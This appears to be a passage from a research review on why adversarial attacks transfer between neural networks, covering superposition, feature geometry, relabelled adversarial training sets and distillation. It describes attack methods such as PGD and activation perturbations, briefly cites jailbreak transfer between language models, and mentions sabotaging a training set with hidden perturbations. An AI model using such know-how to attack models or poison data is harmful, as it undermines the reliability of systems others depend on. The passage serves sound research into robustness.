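When the attacker adds evidence only for class 3, P switches from class 2 to class 1, but R's lead for the correct answer grows. According to the formula, the best perturbation for moving an input from class 2 to class 1 is proportional to $(1, -1, 1.41)$ in P and $(1, -1, -1.41)$ in R. These two vectors are at right angles, so the best attack on P does not change the gap between R's scores for those two classes.

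PGD, which does not use the formula, found nearly the same perturbations as the formula predicts. Their average cosine with the predicted direction was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, while random directions averaged 0. The match is a weaker test than it appears, because PGD follows the gradient, which in a linear network is already close to the formula. However, a version with a ReLU on its output gave almost identical figures. Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reached a cosine of 0.55 with 90 classes.

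Two further experiments linked the vulnerability to superposition. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When it had only two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1% as the number of classes rose from two to eight.

Stevinson and colleagues also proved that two networks share their best attacks if their features differ only by a rotation. A rotation (or reflection) is a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, which leaves every length and angle unchanged. If the second network has $W_e' = QW_e$ and $w_c' = Qw_c$ for every class $c$, its best attack is

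$$(QW_e)^\top Q(w_t - w_s) = W_e^\top Q^\top Q(w_t - w_s) = W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$$

So the individual neurons can behave quite differently in the two networks, as long as the angles between the features are the same. No rotation turns P into R, because class 3 leans towards a different class in each.

The proof does not show that networks must share an arrangement of features for attacks to transfer. Rotating the features in this way leaves every output unchanged, and any two networks with identical outputs are open to the same attacks, even if their internal representations do not align. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) analyses this case.

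### Correlated inputs and transfer

Separately trained networks will not match perfectly, so Stevinson and colleagues measured how similar their arrangements become and how often attacks transfer. They trained networks from different random starting weights under three conditions. In the uncorrelated condition, the inputs were independent. In the paired condition, each input of one class became active together with an input of another class. In the global condition, the classes were ordered in a ring. For each sample, the researchers picked a random point on the ring, and the inputs of classes near that point were most likely to be active, so neighbouring classes were often active together.

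To compare two networks, the researchers listed the cosine between every pair of class directions in each network and correlated the two lists. Rotating all of a network's directions together does not change this correlation, but it drops if the two networks place different classes next to each other. The table gives the average correlation over 45 pairs of networks for each condition and size, and the transfer rate reported for each condition.

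| Condition | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 30 in 10 | Similarity, 90 in 30 | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 98% |

Similarity is low in the uncorrelated condition because the random starting weights determine the order of the six directions around the circle. There are 60 possible orders, counting rotations and reflections as the same, and none is better than another when the inputs are independent and all the classes are alike. Correlations make some orders better than others, and the global condition leaves essentially one order.

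In the uncorrelated condition, every network learned from the same distribution and exceeded 95% accuracy, but attacks rarely transferred, so common data and high accuracy were not enough for transfer. The networks agreed on nearly all ordinary inputs but had different weaknesses, like networks P and R.

This does not refute Ilyas and colleagues. Their explanation predicts that attacks rarely transfer when they exploit errors rather than useful features, and the attacks in the uncorrelated condition exploited errors. The global condition is harder for them to explain, because 98% of attacks transferred there. Those attacks also exploited errors, since the correct class never changed. Nakkiran's bugs hardly ever transferred, but errors can transfer when the training data lead separate networks to make the same errors.

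Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations in the training data across the three conditions, and the feature arrangements and transfer rates changed with them. The researchers therefore see dataset statistics and internal features as successive parts of one causal explanation of transfer. Correlations in the data constrain the arrangement of features, the arrangement determines the interference, and the interference determines which perturbations succeed. On this view, networks trained on the same strong correlations end up with the same weaknesses.

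The experiment directly manipulated only the correlations in the data, and it shows that they affect transfer. The claim that they do so through the arrangement of features rests on the formula and on the finding that similarity and transfer rise together. Changing the arrangement while keeping the data fixed would be a more direct test, and researchers have come close to this by decorrelating the features of two models.

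In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) examined the first link with real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appear in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained networks to compress and reconstruct these records. In one network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a ring. The researchers found the same ring by analysing the word records without a network, so the correlations in the text were enough to predict it.

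Their results also suggest that interference can be useful rather than only noise. The direction for "Christmas" overlapped with the one for "December", and because the words often occur together, the overlap helped the network reconstruct both. In the simplest case, two features are always equal and share a single dimension, each with a weight of 0.71. The network's estimate of each feature is then half its own value plus half the other's, which is exactly right because the two are equal. If an attacker changes only the second feature, the estimate of the first shifts by half that change. This vulnerability comes from an overlap that also encodes a predictive statistic of the data, so both accounts of transfer describe it correctly.

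However, the data alone did not determine the arrangement. In an artificial example, Prieto and colleagues gave twelve features ring-shaped correlations and varied the number of dimensions in a network with a ReLU. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a ring. With six to ten, they formed pairs of opposite directions, and with twelve they were perpendicular.

Training choices mattered in the text experiment too. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Keeping every word separate and relying on the ReLU to remove interference takes larger weights than letting related words share directions, so the penalty favours sharing. Networks trained on identical data can therefore arrange their features differently if their widths or training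 penalties differ. If the causal chain is right, attacks should transfer less well between them.

### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next looked for the same effects in vision transformers trained from scratch on small photographs. They inserted a narrow layer of adjustable width just before the class scores. Each row of the weight matrix after this layer serves as the direction $w_c$ for one class.

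The test concerns an attack's side effects on other classes. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. If interference is responsible, the side effect on any third class $c$ should follow $w_c^\top(w_t - w_s)$. The researchers compared this prediction with each perturbation's effect on the score of class $c$, estimated from the gradient of that score. They left out the source and target classes, which the attack changes by design. The table shows the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255.

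| Width of the inserted layer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between class directions | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 57.6% | 78.2% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Accuracy under attack | 11.5% | 12.9% | 13.4% | 13.8% |

The prediction works best in the narrowest layer, where it is also least surprising because all ten scores depend on the same two numbers. An attack can hardly change two of the scores without changing the others in a fixed pattern. A ResNet-50 with the same narrow layer reached 94.5% accuracy and a correlation of 0.80, so low accuracy does not explain the match.

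The effect also appeared without an inserted layer. As the researchers increased weight decay in an ordinary vision transformer, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in its representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The last row of the table fits the theory less well. Widening the layer from two to ten cut the overlap between class directions by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that low capacity alone does not explain the vulnerability, because the narrow networks did worse on blurred and noisy images but were about equally weak against attacks. Interference between the classes in the final layer shapes the side effects of an attack, but the same figures imply that it is not the main reason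 these transformers are vulnerable. The main reason may be interference in earlier layers. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, and accept that other causes exist.

The image experiments provide indirect evidence about transfer. Transformers trained from different random starting weights had very similar patterns of overlap between classes, with a correlation of 0.99 at a width of two and 0.80 at a width of ten. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had neighbouring directions. The researchers report no transfer rates between these transformers, so they did not test on photographs whether similar overlap leads to transfer. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that jailbreaks, prompts that circumvent a language model's safety training, transfer more reliably between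 models with more similar representations.

The first link also works differently for photographs. Each CIFAR-10 image has only one label, so classes cannot occur together as they do in the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the arrangement instead reflects which classes a network tends to confuse. To check this, they took a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other images and fine-tuned it to nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With little confusion left between classes, the directions were almost evenly spaced and their order varied randomly between runs. If shared arrangements cause transfer, attacks should transfer less often between these fine-tuned networks than between networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

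## Whether the two accounts make different claims

Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as a complement to explanations based on data, not a replacement for them. The two accounts can disagree only if "the networks share features" means more than "the networks react alike". The phrase can mean at least three things:

- **Matching responses:** the same small changes to the input have the same effect on both networks' outputs.
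- **Matching representations:** a rotation, or some other linear map, turns one network's activations into the other's.
- **Matching computation:** both networks reach their answer by the same causal steps, so the same internal intervention has the same effect in each.

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) separates functional measures of similarity, which compare outputs, from representational measures, which compare activations. Researchers also have to intervene on the networks to establish that they compute their outputs in the same way. Suppose two networks each have a hidden layer of three neurons, with activations $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ on every input. One network outputs the third activation, and the other outputs the sum of the first two. Their activations and outputs are always identical. But if a researcher sets the third neuron to zero, the first network's output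 drops to zero and the second's stays the same.

Similar activations do not guarantee similar outputs. Two networks could both represent the animal and the background of a photograph, while one classifies it by the animal and the other by the background. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks exactly and simulated nonlinear ones. They found that networks can be similar in either representation or function without being similar in the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity does guarantee functional similarity, but its result concerns the information that representations preserve. Even in that setting, functional similarity does not guarantee representational similarity, because two models can preserve everything a task requires and discard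 different irrelevant details.

### Matching responses

Matching responses cannot explain transfer, because they are very nearly the same thing. A derivation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) makes this precise. Let $\hat\ell$ be the loss of the source model and $\ell$ the loss of the target model. A small perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's loss by about $\delta^\top \nabla_x \ell$. An attacker who can see only the source model, and has an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, does best to follow the source's gradient:

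$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell}{\lVert\nabla_x\hat\ell\rVert}$$

An attacker with access to the target could raise its loss by $\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert$. The transferred attack achieves this fraction of that increase:

$$\frac{\hat\delta^\top\nabla_x\ell}{\varepsilon\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert} = \frac{\nabla_x\hat\ell^\top\,\nabla_x\ell}{\lVert\nabla_x\hat\ell\rVert\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell\rVert}$$

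The right-hand side is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the source's gradient is $(3, 4)$, the target's is $(5, 0)$ and the budget is 0.1, the transferred attack is $(0.06, 0.08)$ and raises the target's loss by 0.3. A direct attack would raise it by 0.5, so the ratio is 0.6, which equals the cosine.

The gradient describes how a network responds to small changes in its input, so the cosine between the two networks' gradients measures how well their responses match. The same cosine measures how well the attack transfers, so saying that attacks transfer because the responses match restates the transfer without explaining it.

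Gradient alignment does not predict transfer perfectly. The formula assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the distance the attack covers. A transfer rate also counts changed labels, and whether a label changes depends on the size of the target's gradient and on how close the image already is to another class. Gradient alignment is still a useful predictor because researchers can calculate it without running an attack. In tests on handwritten 8s and 9s, it correlated significantly with transfer across several kinds of classifier. Both accounts have to explain why the gradients align.

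Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, used transfer to measure how similar two networks are. Their score is the logarithm of the average transfer rate in both directions. Among 69 ImageNet classifiers of similar accuracy, the basic type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, affected the score most. The score helps identify which design choices go with transfer, but because it is calculated from transfer rates, it cannot explain why two networks are open to the same attacks.

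### One function, two representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues ask what happens when two networks compute exactly the same function through different representations. The first network turns an input $x$ into $H$ activations $\phi(x)$ and reads its output from them with weights $w$, so that $f(x) = w^\top\phi(x)$. The second has activations $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. Its output is

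$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^\top w)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}\phi(x) = f(x)$$

The two networks give the same output on every input, including perturbed ones, so any attack on the input changes both outputs in the same way.

Now suppose the attacker adds a perturbation $d$ to the activations instead. The first network's output changes by $w^\top d$ and the second's by $w^\top Q d$, and these generally differ. For example, if the first network stores a quantity in neuron 1 and the second stores it in neuron 2, raising neuron 1 changes the first network's output but not the second's.

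The paper calculates how much of the damage carries over when $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection. With a limit on the length of $d$, the strongest attack on the first network points along $w$. The transfer ratio, meaning the change in the second network's output divided by the change in the first's, is then

$$R = \frac{w^\top Q w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

This is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and a random direction. It averages zero and is as likely to be negative as positive, so half the time the attack pushes the second network's output away from what the attacker wants. Its absolute value averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, and the probability that its absolute value is at least $t$ is at most $2\exp(-(H-1)t^2/2)$.

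| Dimensions, $H$ | Average size of $R$ | Upper limit on the chance that the size of $R$ is at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.071 | 0.16 |
| 512 | 0.035 | 0.00007 |
| 2,048 | 0.018 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

With 512 dimensions, an activation attack typically keeps about 3.5% of its effect. The average fraction kept falls only as one over the square root of the dimension $H$, while the chance of keeping a large fraction falls exponentially. A heading in the paper describes the magnitude of harm itself as falling exponentially with dimension, which is not true of the average.

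The second network has the same features as the first, but in different coordinates. The attack fails because the attacker adds the same vector $d$ to both networks' activations, and its entries stand for different things in each. An attacker who knew $Q$ could add $Q^{-1}d$ to the second network instead, which would change its output by $w^\top Q\,Q^{-1}d = w^\top d$, the same change that $d$ causes in the first. Activation attacks of this kind therefore test whether two networks keep their features in the same coordinates, which is a stricter condition than matching representations.

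The theorem also raises a difficulty for the superposition account. The proof by Stevinson and colleagues covers rotations, which preserve the angles between features, but an invertible matrix can change those angles, and may even make two overlapping directions perpendicular. If $W_e$ holds the directions in which a network writes its input features, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the weights that read the correct and the wrong class, the best attack on the transformed network is

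$$(Q^{-1}W_e)^\top Q^\top(w_t - w_s) = W_e^\top(w_t - w_s)$$

This is also the best attack on the original network. The angles between the written directions have changed, but the reading weights have changed to compensate, so the same interference reaches the output. Two networks can therefore share a weakness even if their features are not at similar angles. In the trained networks of Stevinson and colleagues, the written and read directions were nearly the same, so comparing angles was a reasonable substitute for comparing interference.

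### Activation attacks on image classifiers

Gupta and colleagues looked for the same contrast in ten ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, varying only the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would turn all of them into a chosen other class. In some runs they added it to the images, and in others to the activations at one of four depths. They computed it on one, three, five or seven networks at once and tested it on networks they had left out.

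Image perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the source networks, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations worked on the source networks but mostly failed on new ones. Larger budgets made the attacks stronger on the source networks without improving transfer, and adding source networks did not seem to help. Attacks on the earliest of the four layers occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there.

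The input attacks used large budgets, from 0.25 to 1.0 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest is about eight times the common CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 and large enough to add a visible pattern to the image. Some of the transfer may therefore have little to do with faint perturbations. The failure of the activation attacks is easier to interpret, but it has two possible causes. Networks trained from different seeds could have the same features in different neurons, or different features altogether. Adding the same numbers to each network's activations would fail in either case. Gupta and colleagues accept that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

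### What transfer reveals about internals

If two networks carried out the same computation from pixels to label, every input perturbation that fooled one would fool the other. So when a perturbation fails to transfer, the networks must differ somewhere inside, though possibly only in the weights of the last layer. Successful transfer is compatible with matching internals, but also with two quite different ways of computing similar functions.

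Successful transfer can still be evidence that two networks have matching internals. How strong that evidence is depends on how often networks with different internals are vulnerable to the same attacks. If they were half as likely to share a weakness as networks with matching internals, one successful transfer would double the odds of a match. If they were equally likely to share it, the odds would not change. Researchers therefore need to estimate how often different internals produce similar behaviour.

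Networks that behave alike but differ internally are easy to construct mathematically, but training may seldom produce them. Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights forces a network to use representations specific to its task, while good generalisation and robustness to noise in the input do not. Multiplying an activation by 1,000 and dividing the weight applied to it by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged, but a small error in that weight then has 1,000 times the effect. Rotations don't amplify errors this way because they preserve lengths. If ordinary training favours solutions that tolerate small errors in the weights, it rules out some of the internal differences the theorem allows, and similar behaviour becomes better evidence of similar internals.

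In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Klause and Bunzel (2025) tested whether attacks transfer better between networks with similar representations. They compared 20 convolutional networks using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images and does not change when a layer's activations are rotated. No attack showed a consistent correlation between similarity and transfer across the networks. AlexNet, VGG and DenseNet models showed signs of a correlation, but ResNet and RegNet models did not.

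This is weak evidence against a connection, because there was little variation to explain. The average similarity of two networks varied only between 0.32 and 0.57, and most attacks transferred more than 90% of the time. Those transfer rates are also hard to interpret, because they are higher than the 87% average for attacks on the source networks themselves, and transferred attacks normally do worse than direct ones.

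### Where the predictions differ

The two accounts make different predictions if "internals" means a network's representations or computation. If it meant the network's responses, two networks with different internals would, by definition, not share attacks.

| Case | Data-statistics account | Shared-features account |
|---|---|---|
| Both models exploit the same statistics of the same data, but their internals differ | Perturbations transfer | Perturbations rarely transfer |
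| The training data differ and have no exploited statistic in common, but the internals are similar | Perturbations rarely transfer | Perturbations transfer |
| A perturbation exploits a quirk of the computation and carries no predictive statistic | It does not transfer, except by chance | It transfers to any network with the same quirk |

The uncorrelated condition of Stevinson and colleagues cannot test the case in which networks have the same data but different internals. Both accounts predict low transfer in that condition, because the networks arranged their features differently and the attacks exploited errors.

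*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with target models that do not learn their features. These classifiers use histograms of oriented gradients, which record the directions of edges in each small region of an image by a fixed formula. One-step FGSM perturbations, computed on the convolutional network VGG16 with a budget of 4/255, cut the classifiers' accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value.

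The larger drops are misleading because the researchers tested the classifiers on images used to train them. In one configuration, the attack reduced the accuracy of a kernel support vector machine, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries, from 74.3% to 31.0%. But its accuracy in cross-validation, on images held out from training, had been only 33.4%, so the attack may have done little more than disrupt memorised answers. A linear version is more informative because it had hardly memorised anything, scoring 42.0% on the training images and 41.3% in cross-validation. The attack still reduced its accuracy to 27.4%.

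This favours the data-statistics account a little, but there are other explanations. The researchers did not compare the attack with random noise of the same size, and FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 combinations of classifier and settings, which could happen if part of the effect were plain noise. VGG16 was also pretrained on ImageNet before it was trained on CIFAR-10. A supporter of shared features could add that convolutional networks detect edges in their early layers, so the internals are not completely different.

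Networks trained on different data can be similar internally only if something other than the training data can make them alike. Architecture may be able to. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* compared untrained networks with one another and found an average universality score of 0.223, against 0.030 for random noise. The untrained networks had learned nothing from any dataset, but the comparison used the same natural images for each network, and the structure of those images may have contributed to the score.

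Shared internals can make a perturbation transfer even when it exploits a quirk of the network and carries no predictive statistic. If someone rotates a hidden layer of the network that Nakkiran attacked and adjusts the next weights to match, every one of his bugs will fool the rotated copy. It is less clear whether separately trained networks ever develop the same quirk.

To identify a quirk, researchers must show that a perturbation carries no information about the class. Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on perturbed CIFAR-10 images labeled with the attacker's randomly chosen classes. A network trained on images with ordinary perturbations classified 62.0% of normal test images correctly. One trained on images perturbed by Nakkiran's method scored 11.3%, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

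Crawford and colleagues also found that a change in training can reduce the quirks while leaving the predictive features as fragile as before. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, which penalises solutions whose loss rises steeply when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 3/255, it lowered the share of largely network-specific perturbations from 39.6% to 16.2%. Manipulating features that other networks also used still took an average change of 0.013 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.051 in adversarially trained networks. The two weaknesses can therefore vary separately, but the result doesn't explain why one of them transfers, because the researchers identified the shared features by their effect on other networks.

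A supporter of the data-statistics account could also claim the 98% transfer in the global condition of Stevinson and colleagues, even though it looks like a shared quirk. Neighbouring classes were often active together in that condition, so an input that belongs to one class can also correlate with its neighbour's label. Under the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, such a correlation is a useful feature of the training data, even though the labelling rule does not use it.

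### Do the data act only through the internals?

The two accounts may describe different stages of one process, as Stevinson and colleagues' causal chain suggests. Learned features are also a step in Ilyas and colleagues' explanation. If the data cause the features and the features cause transfer, both accounts can be right.

This reply changes the question to one of mediation: whether the data affect transfer only through the networks' internals. Taken literally, the answer is trivially yes, because a trained network's response to an image depends only on its architecture and weights. If someone deleted the training set after training, every perturbation would transfer exactly as before. The question is informative only if the proposed mediator is narrower than the complete set of weights. The natural candidate is the similarity of the two networks' representations or computation.

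If the data affect transfer only through feature similarity, changing the data would not alter transfer unless the similarity also changed, while changing the similarity alone would alter it. Similar features may instead be a by-product. As in the Gaussian example, networks that approach the same best function would share weaknesses however they computed it. They might also tend to develop similar features, so similarity and transfer would rise together across datasets without one causing the other.

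Transfer does not always require similar representations, because two networks can compute similar functions using different representations. The claim that transfer happens through shared representations can therefore be true, at most, of networks produced by ordinary training.

The experiment with three kinds of correlation fits either view, because Stevinson and colleagues changed only the data. In another experiment, they changed the internals directly by forcing one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not perturb that class's inputs. The arrangement of features therefore affects which perturbations an attacker will find, even when the data stay the same. They did not report whether attacks transferred between constrained and unconstrained networks, so the effect of this arrangement on transfer remains untested.

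The constraint also shows that the accounts differ on what makes a feature fragile. For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature's robustness depends on the data distribution and the attacker's budget. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. But if the data and the architecture always led to the same encoding, the two accounts would make the same predictions for every pair of ordinarily trained networks, and researchers could distinguish them only by using networks deliberately made different.

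## Experiments that train on relabelled adversarial images

If ordinary perturbations exploit predictive statistics, a perturbation that pushes a picture of a dog towards "frog" should contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs. A new network could then learn about frogs from altered pictures of dogs. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on adversarial images labelled with the wrong class the attack had targeted. The networks classified unaltered photographs far better than chance. This result is the main experimental evidence for the data-statistics account, but critics have proposed several other explanations for it.

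### How the two datasets work

The experiment has five steps.

1. Train a source network, here a ResNet-50, on ordinary labelled images.
2. Choose a target class for every training image.
3. Run targeted PGD on each image to make the source network assign it to its target class.
4. Store the altered image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered images alone, then test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

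For CIFAR-10, the attack ran for 100 steps with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. Each image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, so a perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each value by about 0.009. To a person, every image still shows its original object but has the wrong label.

Ilyas and colleagues built two datasets that differ only in how the target class was chosen. For the random-label dataset, they drew the target at random. A picture of a dog is as likely to have the label "ship" as any other, so the visible object does not help a network predict the label. For the fixed-permutation dataset, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". The visible object predicts these labels perfectly, but a network that relies on it will classify every new picture of a cat as a deer.

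The Gaussian example used earlier shows how a classifier trained on wrong labels can still classify most ordinary points correctly. Positive points cluster around $(1, 0.1)$. The attack lowers their second coordinate by 0.2, which moves the centre to $(1, -0.1)$, and they are then labelled "negative". Negative points move to a centre of $(-1, 0.1)$ and are labelled "positive". In the new dataset, a high second coordinate still indicates the positive class, but the first coordinate now indicates the wrong class. The best weights are therefore −1 and 40 instead of 1 and 40. A classifier with these weights is right on 91.0% of ordinary points, compared with 98.7% for the original classifier.

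Suppose instead that the attack exploits a bug by shifting the third coordinate, which carries no information about the true label. The new classifier will rely almost completely on that coordinate and score about 49% on ordinary points, no better than chance. Accuracy on ordinary data therefore indicates whether the perturbations contained anything predictive of the true label.

### Results and controls

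The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images after each kind of training.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-permutation dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret than the Restricted ImageNet results because CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so guessing scores 10%. Restricted ImageNet groups 203 of ImageNet's thousand classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects, and 118 of the 203 are dogs. If the test images keep those proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Neither relabelled dataset teaches a network to do that, but a score of 64.4% is less impressive given that baseline.

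The CIFAR-10 results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a test set that other researchers collected later. Networks trained on the random-label and fixed-permutation datasets scored 55% and 44% on it.

Ilyas and colleagues also checked how often the fixed-permutation network predicted the shifted labels, as it would if it had learned from the visible objects. It predicted the correct class for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted class for only 16.2%. The network had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the objects, even though the objects predicted the training labels perfectly.

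The effect disappeared when the source network used to build the datasets was adversarially trained. Perturbations of the same small size rarely change such a network's prediction, so they carry little information about the target class. Training on the new fixed-permutation dataset gave 5.8% accuracy on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so altering and relabelling the images is not enough by itself to produce the effect.

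Nakkiran pointed out that the experiment also implies a way to sabotage a training set. An attacker could push every CIFAR-10 training image towards the next class but leave the correct labels in place, and each image would still look normal. This is the fixed-permutation dataset with its classes renamed, so a network trained on it should give the previous class for 43.7% of new images, calling cats "birds", for instance.

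### From learning to transfer

In these experiments, the new network trained on perturbed images, so training favoured using the information in the perturbations. The target of a transfer attack has trained on ordinary images and may classify them by other cues. The relabelled datasets can therefore show that a statistic is available and that the source network uses it, but not that the target also uses it, as transfer requires.

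Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-permutation dataset of relabelled adversarial images they had made with ResNet-50. They also trained each architecture on ordinary images and measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. These examples more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the relabelled images. The same was true of targeted attacks.

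The data-statistics and shared-features accounts both predict this pattern. Under the data-statistics account, an architecture that readily picks up the statistics ResNet-50 uses should do so in both kinds of training. Under the shared-features account, an architecture that tends to compute the same internal features as ResNet-50 would respond to the same perturbations and learn from them more easily. Five architectures are too few to separate these explanations, since researchers would have to compare architectures that are equally similar to ResNet-50 internally but use different statistics.

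### Leakage of robust features

The new networks may instead have learned from robust features. Engstrom and colleagues give an example in which a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by only 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature is uncorrelated with them before the attack. The attack then raises the feature slightly in every image labelled "cat" and lowers it slightly in every image labelled "dog", which creates a correlation of about 0.1. A network could learn the right rule from this weak correlation.

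Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much accuracy a classifier could get from such traces. He took the ten features of a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10, one for each class. Because the features are linear, he could verify their robustness by calculation. He then trained a new linear classifier on only those features of the relabelled images. It scored 23.5% on ordinary test images after training on the random-label dataset and 6.81% after training on the fixed-permutation dataset.

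Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is the result for Restricted ImageNet. His features and test images come from CIFAR-10, where the corresponding figure is 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share than his comparison suggests. After subtracting the 10% that guessing would achieve, leakage accounts for at least 13.5 of 53.3 percentage points, or about a quarter. The share could be higher because a deep network might extract more from robust features than a linear classifier can.

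The fixed-permutation dataset does not have this problem. In the cats and dogs example, a cat labelled "dog" still has a feature value of about 0.9, so the robust feature points to the wrong answer and the attack can't reverse it. Goh's score of 6.81% is below chance, as expected, and he concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-permutation dataset partly for this reason. Results from datasets made with an adversarially trained source network fit the same explanation. Training on the random-label version gave 25.2% accuracy, close to Goh's figure for random labels, and training on the fixed-permutation version gave 5.8%.

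### Copying the source network

Wallace (2019) proposed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that the new network learns by copying the source network. The source network assigns each altered image to its target class, so the labels are the source network's own outputs. Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation, and it normally uses correct outputs as well as mistakes.

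Wallace showed that a model can learn to classify ordinary test images from another model's mistakes alone, without adversarial perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, with the labels it had given them. A new ResNet-18 trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

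The images can even come from a different task. Wallace trained a small convolutional network to recognise handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network trained only on these labelled pictures recognised 91.04% of handwritten digits. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match the digits raised this to 94.5%.

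Engstrom and colleagues replied that their experiment worked across architectures, so the new networks could not have copied the source network's weights. They argued that the new networks learn the features the source network uses, and that this "feature distillation" is their own hypothesis. In their example, a half-trained network associates green backgrounds with frogs and mislabels a horse on grass as a frog. A new network learns the same association from the mistake, and the association helps it classify ordinary photographs because many frogs appear on green backgrounds.

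The reply works because Ilyas and colleagues tested their new networks on images that the source network had never trained on, so whatever those networks copied must predict the class. The test matters because distillation can also copy a rule that predicts nothing, as another of Wallace's examples shows. He scattered 32 points at random in a square, gave them random labels, and trained a network until it classified all of them correctly. A second network, trained only on adversarial versions of the points with the wrong labels, recovered the original labels of 23 of the 32 points. Guessing would do as well only about once in a hundred attempts. The random labels contained no regularity to learn, so the second network must have copied part of an arbitrary decision boundary, which would be useless for new points with new random labels.

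However, the term "feature distillation" does not specify what the features are inside either network. In the clothing experiment, the labels record only how the first network applies its rule for digits to dresses and shoes. The second network could recover that rule only because it generalised similarly from clothing to digits. So the two networks must have had similar inductive biases as well as a shared source of labels. The same may be true of training on adversarial images, where both networks also have to respond to patterns that never occur in ordinary photographs.

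### When the theory predicts success

Two mathematical analyses explain how a network can learn the right rule from mislabelled images. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, studied a network with one hidden layer and two classes, trained for an unlimited time. Their main assumption is that the training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, treated as vectors, are nearly perpendicular to one another. An earlier theorem shows that the sign of the network's output for a new image $z$ then matches the sign of

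$$F(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n y_n\, x_n^\top z$$

where $y_n = \pm 1$ is the correct label and the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive. The network in effect compares $z$ with every training image and lets each one vote for its own class.

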